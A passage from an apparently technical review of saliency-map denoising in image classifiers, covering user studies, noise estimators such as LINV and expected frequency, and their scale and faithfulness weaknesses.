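| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |

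A person's group explained about 9% of the variation in scores for the huskies ($\eta^2=0.089$, a moderate effect) and about 4% for the leaves ($\eta^2=0.042$, a small effect). For the foxes, the groups did not differ significantly. SmoothGrad was the only method that significantly improved scores over having no map for both the huskies and the leaves, and Colin and colleagues called it the most useful method overall.

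For denoising, the comparison with the raw gradient matters more. SmoothGrad led the raw gradient by 8.4 percentage points on the huskies and by almost nothing on the leaves. The reported tests compare each method with no map, so they don't establish that SmoothGrad was better than the raw gradient. On the huskies, its lead shrank from 14.8 points in the first session to 5.7 in the second and 4.7 in the third. Perhaps people could learn the same rule from the raw maps but needed more examples. The SmoothGrad groups took longer on average than the raw-gradient groups in all three scenarios.

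Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant feature explains the difference between scenarios. The husky network used large areas of background, such as snow. A raw gradient map shows such an area as scattered dots, so viewers can't easily tell whether the network uses the whole area or many small details in it. The leaf network seemed to use veins and edges, which are already fine, so smoothing had little to fix. This would also explain why Grad-CAM did best on the huskies and had no advantage on the leaves. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it can be tested, because it implies that denoising should help people most when the model relies on broad regions.

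They have another explanation for the fox results. A map shows where to look, but if it highlights the ears of both species, a viewer still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted patches of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the patches were more alike. They suggest that maps stop being useful above some level of similarity, but Integrated Gradients maps of the leaves helped significantly despite a similarity of 0.411, slightly above every value for the foxes. The idea is plausible, but one pair of fox species is too little evidence to settle it. If it is right, better denoising won't help in such cases.

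### Can people spot a model's mistakes?

Predicting a model is different from checking it. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind RectGrad, studied checking with *HIVE*, their framework for testing visual explanations on people. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, for a total of 950 participants. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, so the studies did not test denoised gradient maps.

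In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for bird species, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But no group judged the predictions without an explanation, so some of the effect may come from a general tendency to agree with a computer.

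A second task avoids this problem. Participants saw maps for four possible classes, without the class names, and picked the one they thought was correct. Guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM on birds, they scored 71.2% when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, so the maps barely helped them find the right answer when the model had made a mistake. On ImageNet, they scored 51.2% and 30.0%. Telling participants the true class made them slightly less accurate, perhaps because they looked for the map that best covered the object.

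Two other studies did include SmoothGrad. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps to judge whether a network relied more on the picture or on a caption written in it. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each person did six tasks. If each task involved one judgement, the margin of error is about six points, so the maps may have helped slightly. People were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

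The participants in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* did somewhat better. Some of the models they judged had learned a false clue from the background, because every bird in the training set was against sky and every dog was in a bamboo forest. Participants rated how strongly they would recommend each model. With both raw gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for a model with the false clue. With Integrated Gradients, both medians were 3. Raw and smoothed maps both helped people notice the problem, though some still recommended the faulty model. There was no sign that denoising helped, although medians on such a coarse scale can hide a modest difference.

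The same study tested other faults, including wrong training labels and a network with a randomised top layer. According to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), participants detected these faults from the model's predictions rather than from the maps. This suggests that any debugging study should include a control group that sees the predictions but no maps.

### Do people prefer cleaner maps?

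The evidence is much clearer on which maps people like. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate raw-gradient maps from three networks on a scale from 1 to 5. One network had normal training, one had adversarial training, and the third had adversarial training plus a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Because the denoising happens through training, the maps describe different classifiers. The images came from CIFAR-10 and from FMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

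| | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information to understand the model's decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the model's classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Sufficiency rose by about 1.4 standard deviations from the first network to the third, which is a very large gain. Blurring added only 0.06 to trust, so nearly all the extra trust came with adversarial training. Participants called the normal maps "too noisy" and praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object better.

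Yet the networks participants trusted more were less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.9% with normal training to 80.5% with adversarial training and 80.8% with blurring added. Adversarial training made the networks much harder to fool, but participants were rating their trust in individual classifications. They had no information about robustness, so their trust seems to have depended on how the maps looked.

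*AIM* (2025), which trains a network to focus on fewer regions, reports a similar preference. Its 107 participants made 2,675 choices between pairs of Grad-CAM maps and picked the new network's map 70.7% of the time. The maps weren't denoised pixel gradients, and a choice between two maps doesn't show whether either helps people understand a model.

People's preference for explanations can also outweigh accuracy. In the HIVE studies, participants said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were at least 6.2 points more accurate, or 10.9 points in high-risk settings such as autonomous driving. Their confidence in their own understanding also dropped after they learned their scores on the task.

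*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on a fine-grained scale, because people's opinions of such ratings differ widely. The criticism concerns explanations built from example patches, but "sufficient information" is also a vague concept.

A study can test people on a task before showing them the maps side by side. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw one heatmap and an image masked to show only the highlighted part, and had to name the object. After answering, they saw the full image, its label and the heatmaps from all four methods in the study, none of which was a denoised gradient. This order kept the comparison from influencing their answers, and every method revealed the same amount of the image. But the task only tests whether a map keeps the object's recognisable parts, and the network may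 not have used those parts.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies that measured performance rather than opinion. Saliency maps sometimes helped people, but quite often they had no effect or even made people perform worse. The benefits usually appeared only where the model was wrong if the task was about the model, such as predicting its output, and only where the model was right if the task was to classify the image. Which saliency method was used and how the map was displayed had surprisingly little effect. A denoising method that people clearly prefer may therefore make no measurable difference to what they can do with the map.

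## How can the noise in a single map be estimated?

Researchers can check whether a denoised map is actually less noisy before they ask whether it helps anyone. Like saliency maps, grainy photographs have no noise-free version to compare against, so image-processing researchers have found ways to estimate noise from a single image. Each method relies on assumptions about the noise and the underlying image, and saliency maps don't always fit them.

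### Total variation

Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, divide the sum by the number of pixels. For a map $\mathcal{S}$ with $h$ rows and $w$ columns:

$$\mathrm{ATV}(\mathcal{S}) = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} |\mathcal{S}_i-\mathcal{S}_j|$$

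Here $\mathcal{N}$ contains every pair of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. Before the formula is applied, the map's absolute values are clipped at the 99th percentile and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the map's original units don't matter.

Average total variation can make a clean edge look noisier than a stray pixel, because neighbours also differ at a real edge. In a 5 × 5 map of zeros with a single 1 in the centre, the 1 differs from four neighbours, so the average total variation is 4/25, or 0.16. A 5 × 5 map with two columns of zeros and three columns of ones has five differing pairs, so its average is 5/25, or 0.20.

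Goh and colleagues also repeatedly blur the map and shrink it by a factor of 1.5, taking the measurement at each size until the map is less than 30 pixels across. The area under the curve of these measurements reflects coarse blotches as well as fine speckle. Averaging Integrated Gradients over five random-noise baselines instead of using one reduced this area from 1.62 to 1.52 on one network and from 1.54 to 1.43 on another.

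Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, remove the scale differently, by subtracting the map's mean and dividing by the mean absolute value of the result. They needed this to measure speckle caused by the network's architecture. Many networks shrink their internal maps with a convolution that moves two pixels at a time, so each input pixel is multiplied by only some of the filter's weights. In their example, a 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1 moves this way across a 16 × 16 grid. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else. This pattern doesn't reflect any structure in the image, but it is perfectly regular, which matters for the next estimator.

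### Immerkær's filter

Immerkær's 1996 method for estimating noise ignores many edges. For each pixel, it multiplies the values of that pixel and its eight neighbours by the weights below and adds the products.

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Applying the weights (1, −2, 1) across the rows and then down the columns gives the same result, according to the documentation of MedPy, a Python library for medical images. These weights give zero on any steady slope. A straight vertical edge has identical rows, so the downward pass gives zero there too.

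Independent noise doesn't cancel like this. Suppose every pixel contains an independent random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying a random number by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, and the variances of independent numbers add. The four corners contribute 1 each, the four sides 4 each and the centre 16:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{response}) = (4\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 4 + 16)\,\sigma^2 = 36\,\sigma^2$$

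The average squared response divided by 36 therefore estimates the noise variance. In a map $A$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the filter fits in $(H-2)(W-2)$ positions, which gives:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{36(H-2)(W-2)}\sum_{i,j}(A*S)_{ij}^2$$

The filter covers the single spike in nine positions, multiplying it once by each of the nine weights. The squared responses add up to 36, so the estimate is 36/(36 × 9) = 1/9. On a checkerboard of plus and minus 1, all nine products have the same sign, so every response has size 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 and the estimate is 256/36, or about 7.1.

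| 5 × 5 map | Average total variation, without rescaling | Filter's estimate of noise variance | Variance of all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp from 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Vertical edge from 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Single spike of 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Checkerboard of ±1 | 3.20 | 7.1 | 1.0 |

The checkerboard's estimate is seven times too high because its neighbouring values aren't independent. The filter also overestimates the variance of the pattern from Herdt and colleagues, giving 1.8 instead of 0.75. It underestimates the variance of coarse speckle. If the same random value fills each 2 × 2 block, the estimate is a ninth of the true variance, and with 4 × 4 blocks it is a thirty-sixth. A method that only enlarges the grains of speckle would therefore appear to have removed most of the noise.

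The filter also treats some real structure as noise. A vertical line one pixel wide gives zero, but the same line at 45 degrees adds 70 to the sum of squared responses for each pixel of its length, almost twice what an isolated spike adds. Leaf veins run at all angles, so if a network uses them, they would raise the noise score of a faithful map.

The formula above is the version that Myana and colleagues apply to saliency maps. The original used absolute values, as *Note on Implementation of “Fast Noise Variance Estimation” by J. Immerkær* (2019) sets out:

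$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{\pi/2}}{6(W-2)(H-2)}\sum_{i,j}|(A*S)_{ij}|$$

The 6 is the square root of 36, and $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ converts the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable into its standard deviation. The two versions give similar estimates for Gaussian noise but different ones when the map contains outliers. For one spike of height 1 in an otherwise empty 224 × 224 map, the squared version gives a variance of 0.00002 and the absolute version gives 0.000000005, about 4,400 times smaller. Saliency maps often contain a few extreme values, so a paper needs to report which version it used.

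MedPy assumes additive Gaussian noise that is equally strong everywhere in the image. Maier (2013), who wrote its code, warns that the estimate tends to be too low when the noise is weak. The noise in gradients may not fit these assumptions, so the result for a saliency map is best treated as a measure of fine-scale roughness.

### Reading noise from patches

Chen, Zhu and Heng (2015), in *An Efficient Statistical Method for Image Noise Level Estimation*, base their method on the similarity between small patches of a clean image. Combining a handful of patterns, such as flat areas, slopes and edges, can produce nearly all of these patches. Independent noise varies in every direction, so in any direction where clean patches hardly vary, the variation comes from the noise alone.

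The method cuts the image into overlapping 8 × 8 patches and writes each one as a list of numbers. It computes the covariance matrix, which records how these numbers vary together. The matrix's eigenvalues give the variance along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalues reflect both structure and noise, and the rest should be close to the noise variance, $\sigma^2$.

Earlier methods used the smallest eigenvalue to estimate the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which gives too low a value because the eigenvalues scatter randomly around $\sigma^2$ and the lowest of many is bound to fall below it. Chen and colleagues instead remove the largest eigenvalue repeatedly until the mean of the rest equals their median. Any remaining structural eigenvalue should pull the mean above the median.

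Suppose the eigenvalues are 40, 10, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Their mean is 7.9 and their median is 1.1. Removing the 40 lowers the mean to 2.5 and the median to 1.05. Removing the 10 as well brings both to 1.0, so the method stops and returns 1.0. The older rule would have returned 0.8.

This method correctly estimates the noise in a checkerboard as 0, whereas Immerkær's filter gave 7.1. All the patches are the same pattern or its negative, so only one eigenvalue is nonzero, and the method removes it before estimating the noise. Comparing the two estimates on a real map can therefore show whether its speckle is regular.

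### LINV, a noise score for saliency maps

Myana and colleagues turned these two estimators into scores for saliency maps. LINV stands for log-inverse noise variance:

$$\mathrm{LINV} = -\log_{10}(\sigma^2)$$

A higher score means a cleaner map, and each additional point corresponds to a tenfold drop in variance. LINV-C uses Immerkær's filter, and LINV-P uses the patch method with non-overlapping patches. Because the patches don't overlap, there are fewer of them, which makes the estimate less precise, but a twofold error in the variance changes the score by only 0.3 points.

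One reason to use a score like LINV is that it needs only the map itself, so it takes less computation than measuring how much a map changes when the image changes, which requires many maps. With 100 images, 50 altered copies of each and 200 steps per map, that measurement takes a million forward and backward passes through the network.

They used the scores to test their own method, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG). Like Integrated Gradients, it follows a path from a baseline to the image. At each step, the model's output changes by some amount, and ERIG divides that change among all the input values. Input value $i$, with gradient $g_i$, gets the share

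$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

The shares add up to 1 and are as even as possible while keeping the weighted average of the squared gradients above a chosen threshold. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes them more even. For three inputs with gradients 0, 1 and 2, a temperature of 3 gives shares of 0.16, 0.23 and 0.61, and a temperature of 30 gives 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36. IDGI, which uses the squared gradients directly, would give 0, 0.2 and 0.8. A sudden spike in one gradient therefore changes an ERIG map less than an IDGI map, and raising the temperature reduces the change further.

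The main experiment used random samples of ImageNet images and six networks, three of them transformers. All methods that follow a path took 200 steps from a black baseline, except that Blur Integrated Gradients gradually blurs the image instead. SmoothGrad used 50 copies with 10% noise, and ERIG a temperature of 3. These are the scores for ResNet101, a convolutional network:

| Method | LINV-C | LINV-P |
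|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6.59 | 6.49 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 6.65 | 6.61 |
| Guided IG | 7.97 | 7.91 |
| IDGI | 9.43 | 9.40 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.14 | 9.92 |
| ERIG | 16.81 | 16.78 |

ERIG came first on all six networks, 6.7 to 10.5 points ahead of the next method. The two columns are very close. If a regular checkerboard caused much of the roughness, they would differ more, because the patch method would not have counted it.

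On ResNet101, ERIG scores 10.2 points better than Integrated Gradients, which means that the standard deviation of its estimated noise is about 130,000 times smaller. None of the visual comparisons in the paper show a difference close to that large.

### What happens when the map shrinks

Multiplying every value in a map by 0.1 doesn't change which pixels stand out, and once a program rescales the map for display, the picture is identical. But the noise variance falls to a hundredth of its original value, so LINV rises by 2 points. Myana and colleagues concede in an appendix that LINV is not scale-normalised.

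Different methods produce numbers in different units, which affects any comparison between them. If a program stores pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every derivative becomes 255 times smaller and SmoothGrad's score rises by 4.8 points. The score for Integrated Gradients doesn't change, because that method multiplies the gradient by a pixel difference that is now 255 times larger.

In a further experiment, Myana and colleagues averaged each method's maps over 10 noisy copies of the image. Averaging 10 maps with unrelated noise of equal strength cuts the variance tenfold, which raises LINV by 1 point. For IDGI on ResNet101, LINV rose by 4.5 points, which means the variance fell by a factor of about 31,000. This is hard to explain by averaging alone. The maps of the noisy copies must have been much smoother than the map of the original image or had much smaller values, and LINV can't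 distinguish the two.

In the extreme case, a constant map gives every pixel the same importance, so it provides no information about the model's decision. Its noise variance is 0, and its LINV is infinite. This is correct for a measure of noise, since a constant map has none, but it means that a higher LINV can't be taken as a sign of a better explanation.

### How much of ERIG's lead could be scale?

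Myana and colleagues don't separate the effect of scale from real denoising, and the following estimate is not theirs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the output is a probability that rises from 0 to 1, and ERIG divides that rise equally among the input values, each gets 1/150,528, or about 0.0000066.

A map that gives each input this amount with a random sign is pure noise, but its LINV is 10.4, or 9.9 with the three colour channels summed. It would therefore roughly tie with SmoothGrad and beat Integrated Gradients by 3.3 to 3.8 points, purely because its values are small.

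ERIG scores about 6.5 points more than the coin tosses. Its shares are positive, so neighbouring values differ only by how far each share departs from the average. When $g_i^2/\tau$ is small, the formula for the shares is approximately

$$w_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1+\frac{g_i^2-\overline{g^2}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of input values and $\overline{g^2}$ is the average squared gradient. The map is then a constant plus a map of squared gradients divided by $N\tau$. If that squared-gradient map were pure speckle with a standard deviation of 0.0018 (squared gradients of that size come from gradients of about 0.04), dividing it by 150,528 × 3 would give a LINV of 16.8. ERIG's actual score is 16.81.

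So near-uniform weights could account for the whole lead, even if ERIG removed none of the visible speckle. That is an upper limit. The network's real gradients may differ in size, and ERIG may well remove some speckle, but the published scores don't show how much.

Myana and colleagues tested a version that multiplies each share by the sign of the gradient, which is a good check on the first part of this estimate. With nearly equal shares, this should produce something like the coin-toss map, with slightly smaller values because some signs cancel along the path. On ResNet101, its LINV-C was 10.99. Its overlap with the object (the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover) rose from 0.162 to 0.251, so it marked the object better by this measure despite being far noisier by LINV.

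### LINV can rise while the map gets worse

The temperature experiment fits the same explanation. Myana and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.001 to 1,000 and measured fidelity by adding and removing pixels. LINV kept rising, but fidelity and localisation peaked at an intermediate temperature, and they chose 3 as a compromise. By the approximation above, once the temperature is high enough, raising it tenfold adds 2 points to LINV without changing the pattern in the map.

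Changing the baseline had a similar effect on EVA-02, a transformer. With a black baseline, LINV-C was 20.1 and the overlap with the object was 0.132. With a baseline made by shuffling windows of the image, LINV-C rose to 24.6, which means the estimated noise variance fell by a factor of about 30,000, but the overlap fell to 0.027.

They also tried lowering the temperature along the path, from $10^{10}$ near the baseline to $10^{-10}$ near the image. On five networks, this cut LINV by 8.7 to 10.6 points. On ResNet101, it raised LINV-C from 16.81 to 19.77, while the overlap fell from 0.162 to 0.042 and the map became about 700 times more sensitive to small changes in the image. LINV and this kind of sensitivity moved in opposite directions here, although they correlate strongly across methods.

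Myana and colleagues advise using LINV only alongside measures of fidelity and localisation, and their ablations support this. They also reasonably argue that LINV captures noise more directly than sparsity or entropy, which don't depend on where values are in the map. However, this doesn't solve the problem of scale.

### A normalised score

A simple repair is to compare the estimated noise with the total variance of the map:

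$$\mathrm{LINV}_{\text{norm}}=\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\sigma^2}$$

Multiplying the map by 0.1 divides both variances by 100, so the score stays the same. Independent noise scores about 0 at any scale, and so does the coin-toss map. A solid 10 × 10 square of ones in an otherwise empty 224 × 224 map scores 2.3. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowers this to 1.3.

The numerator should be the variance, not the average squared value. Otherwise the uniform background of an ERIG map would count as signal, and adding a constant to any map would improve its score. Herdt and colleagues avoid this in their version of total variation by subtracting the mean first. However, to avoid dividing by zero, they never divide by less than 0.000001, so an ERIG map whose values all lie closer than that to their average would still look smooth just because its numbers are small.

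The normalised score of a constant map is zero divided by zero. The evaluator should report it as undefined and count how often this happens, instead of treating it as perfect. Extreme values can dominate both variances, so it makes sense to clip every map at the same percentile first. Even with clipping, the score rewards blur, so a random map made of large, soft blobs would score very well.

The published results don't include the total variance of each map, so ERIG's normalised score is unknown. Computing the score from saved maps would take almost no time. Chen and colleagues tested their estimator by adding noise of known strength to photographs and checking whether it recovered that strength, and the same test would work on saliency maps. It would show whether the score detects independent noise, but not whether the speckle in a gradient is independent from pixel to pixel.

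## What does spatial frequency show about noise and its removal?

Immerkær's filter measures roughness between neighbouring pixels, so its estimate falls when the grains of speckle merely get bigger. A power spectrum avoids this problem by measuring variation at each scale separately.

### The power spectrum of a map

Fourier analysis describes a row of numbers as a sum of waves. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the row. Broad patches consist mostly of low frequencies, and variation from one pixel to the next needs high ones. The power of a wave is the square of its height, and the power spectrum lists the power at each frequency. Here are the spectra of three made-up rows of eight attribution values:

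| Row | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 4 cycles | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 85% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 1.3 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 |

The first row has some power at three cycles because slow waves can't form a sudden step without faster ones. Sharp edges therefore add high frequencies even when a map has no speckle. A single bright pixel on a dark background has equal power at every frequency. A map of independent random values does too, on average, so the shape of the spectrum can't distinguish one stray pixel from a map full of noise.

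Waves in a two-dimensional map have a direction as well as a frequency. Radial averaging takes the mean power of all waves with the same frequency, whatever their direction, and gives a single curve of power against frequency. Speckle raises the power at the high-frequency end of this curve, called the tail.

### Expected frequency

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, reduce the curve to one number, which they call the expected frequency:

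$$\mathrm{EF}=\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Here $\omega$ is the spatial frequency and $S(\omega)$ is the radially averaged power, normalized to sum to 1. The expected frequency is the average frequency weighted by power, as in the last column of the table. A lower value means a smoother map.

Before computing the spectrum, they replace each attribution value with its rank within the map, divided by the number of values. For example, the values 0.1, 5, 0.2 and 100 become 0.25, 0.75, 0.5 and 1. This avoids the weakness of LINV, because multiplying a map by 0.1 doesn't change any ranks, and it stops a few extreme values from dominating the result.

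However, ranking also magnifies faint noise. Suppose a 224 × 224 map has a bright 10 × 10 square on a background whose values differ by random amounts too small to see. The background covers 99.8% of the pixels, so ranking spreads its differences over 99.8% of the scale, and the map gets nearly the same expected frequency as pure noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that ranks are very sensitive to small variations, and average over 1,000 images to compensate. Averaging makes the result more precise, but it doesn't remove this effect if most of the maps have such a background.

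### How sharp transitions could cause speckle

Spatial frequency describes how attribution values change from one pixel to the next, whereas the high frequency in the earlier function $x+0.1\sin(50x)$ describes how its output fluctuates as one pixel gets brighter. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two. Informally, if neighbouring pixels in the data are strongly correlated, a network whose output has a heavy tail along pixel values also has a gradient with a heavy tail across the image.

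The proof replaces the trained network with a kernel method, which makes predictions by measuring how similar an image is to the training images. For ReLU networks, the similarity behaves much like the Laplace kernel $e^{-|d|}$, where $d$ is the difference between the two images. This function has a sharp peak at $d=0$. The proof then considers a single training image and follows a row of pixels to a place where the image being explained changes from darker to brighter than the training image. At that point, the slope of the Laplace kernel flips. A Gaussian kernel, $e^{-d^2}$, has a rounded peak and no such flip:

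| Difference in brightness at successive pixels | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the Laplace kernel | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.82 | −0.74 |
| Slope of the Gaussian kernel | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.55 |

The Laplace slope jumps by 1.8 between the two middle pixels, compared with 0.4 for the Gaussian. Since a jump contains high spatial frequencies, the sharper kernel gives the gradient a heavier high-frequency tail.

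This argument needs strong assumptions. The kernel description is exact only for infinitely wide networks, the two images have to cross somewhere, and both the images and the network's learned features must vary smoothly across space. Mehrpanah and colleagues concede that nobody has proved that learned features are smooth, and that assuming smooth images rules out sharp changes such as edges, which are common in photographs. The theorem provides a plausible mechanism, but experiments are needed to test whether it explains the speckle of real networks.

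### Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation

To change how sharp the transitions are, they replaced ReLU with softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(x;\beta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, and softplus approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The slope of softplus climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 over an input range of 4.9 when $\beta=0.9$, and over a range of 0.44 when $\beta=10$.

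They trained plain convolutional networks with three to five layers on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Within each data set, they varied only $\beta$ and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. They stopped training once validation accuracy reached 80% on Fashion-MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 or 60% on Imagenette. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that networks learn low frequencies first, so it matters to compare them at a similar stage of training. On all four data sets, expected frequency rose with $\beta$ on average, as the theory predicts.

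When the networks were trained for about 200 epochs without early stopping, the trend was less clear and the smoother networks had lower validation accuracy. The conference poster also mentions this drop in accuracy. A cleaner map may therefore come from a less accurate classifier.

Two further results limit the theory. In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, the raw gradient had a slightly lower expected frequency with ReLU (0.239) than with the smoother activation GELU (0.248), the opposite of the prediction. Batch normalisation made the tail much heavier in convolutional networks.

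The same experiments also test whether shattered gradients cause speckle. If they did, skip connections should have made the tail lighter, but they made it slightly heavier, and depth made little difference. This counts against shattering as the main cause in these networks, though the networks may be too shallow for shattering to matter much.

### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues regard a denoised map as the gradient of a surrogate model $\tilde f$, which is smoother than the original network $f$. For SmoothGrad, the surrogate is the smoothed model. The explanation gap is the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the data $\mathcal{X}$:

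$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f)=\int_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\rVert_2^2\,dx$$

The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition. The gap therefore measures how accurately a map describes the original model at the given input, and any departure from the raw gradient counts as an error.

They don't compute this distance, because most methods never construct their surrogate explicitly. Instead, they measure the absolute change in expected frequency:

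$$\Delta\mathrm{EF}=\left|\mathrm{EF}(\text{raw gradient})-\mathrm{EF}(\text{denoised map})\right|$$

The table shows the expected frequency of each map, with $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ in brackets. The first two are small networks trained on Imagenette, and the other two are standard ImageNet networks.

| Map | ReLU network | Softplus network ($\beta=0.9$) | ResNet50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
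| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |

All values are multiplied by 10,000. The original numbers are far too small to be in cycles per image, so the calculation must include some other constant, and only comparisons between values are meaningful.

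SmoothGrad lowers expected frequency by 27% on the small ReLU network, but by only 3% on the softplus network, 6% on ResNet50 and less than 1% on the vision transformer. By this measure, the amount of noise for SmoothGrad to remove depends heavily on the network. The softplus network's raw gradient is also smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map.

The table probably overstates what softplus usually achieves. It shows a drop of almost half, from 0.390 to 0.202. In the proceedings version of *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, the range of the plots for the 10-seed experiment on Imagenette allows a drop of at most about a third.

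The Grad-CAM value for ResNet50 also needs a correction. The preprint gives 1.133 with a change of 0.130, but 1.133 differs from 0.263 by 0.870. The proceedings version gives 0.133, which matches the stated change. A second table in the preprint, for the two transformers trained on Imagenette, seems to have a similar misprint, giving Grad-CAM on the GELU transformer as 1.197 where 0.197 would make sense. The changes for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation also appear to have been swapped between the two transformers, since each fits the other transformer's column.

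### Does the proxy measure faithfulness?

If $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ is large, the denoised map must differ from the raw gradient, but a small value doesn't show that the two are similar. For example, reversing the first row of eight values, so that it starts with −1 and ends with 1, leaves its power spectrum unchanged, so $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ is zero. Yet the two rows differ at every pixel, and the squared distance between them is 32, the largest possible for rows of eight values made of 1 and −1.

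The proxy does not change when a saliency map is shifted or rotated. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is a serious weakness for maps meant to show where the important pixels are. A method could move all the attribution from the gazelle to the sky and still have a $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ of zero. Maps with different spectra can also have the same average frequency.

Their derivation doesn't rule out such cases. It shows only that, within the family of Laplace kernels, the gap and the proxy scale in the same way as the kernel's width changes. The proxy is unnecessary for signed SmoothGrad, because one can subtract the map from the raw gradient and measure the difference.

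### Filtering high frequencies out of the gradient

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) use the spectrum to remove noise from the map. They trace much of the high-frequency power to max-pooling, which shrinks a network's internal maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. In the backward pass, max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the pixel that had the largest value and zero to the others, while average pooling divides the gradient equally. For a 2 × 2 block, a gradient of 1 becomes 1, 0, 0, 0 with max-pooling and four values of 0.25 with average pooling.

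In ResNet50, high-frequency power jumped at each downsampling step, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling greatly reduced it. An untrained ResNet50 had similar jumps, even though it hadn't learned to rely on anything. This makes expected frequency harder to interpret as a measure of how much a network relies on fine detail.

To check whether the high frequencies carry information, they used the gradient to predict how the model's output changes when the image changes slightly. On ResNet50, removing the gradient's high frequencies barely increased the prediction error, while replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy increased it more. They conclude that the high frequencies can be considered noise, but this conclusion depends on which image changes are tested. Removing high frequencies makes no difference when the change varies slowly across the image, because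 the effects of neighbouring positive and negative derivatives cancel, but those derivatives determine the result when the change alternates from pixel to pixel.

Their method, FORGrad, removes all spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. They chose the cut-off for each network and saliency method by trying different values on 1,280 ImageNet images and keeping the one with the best score for insertion minus deletion, which compares adding and removing the highest-ranked pixels. They then tested it on 1,280 other images. Higher is better:

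| Map, before → after filtering | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
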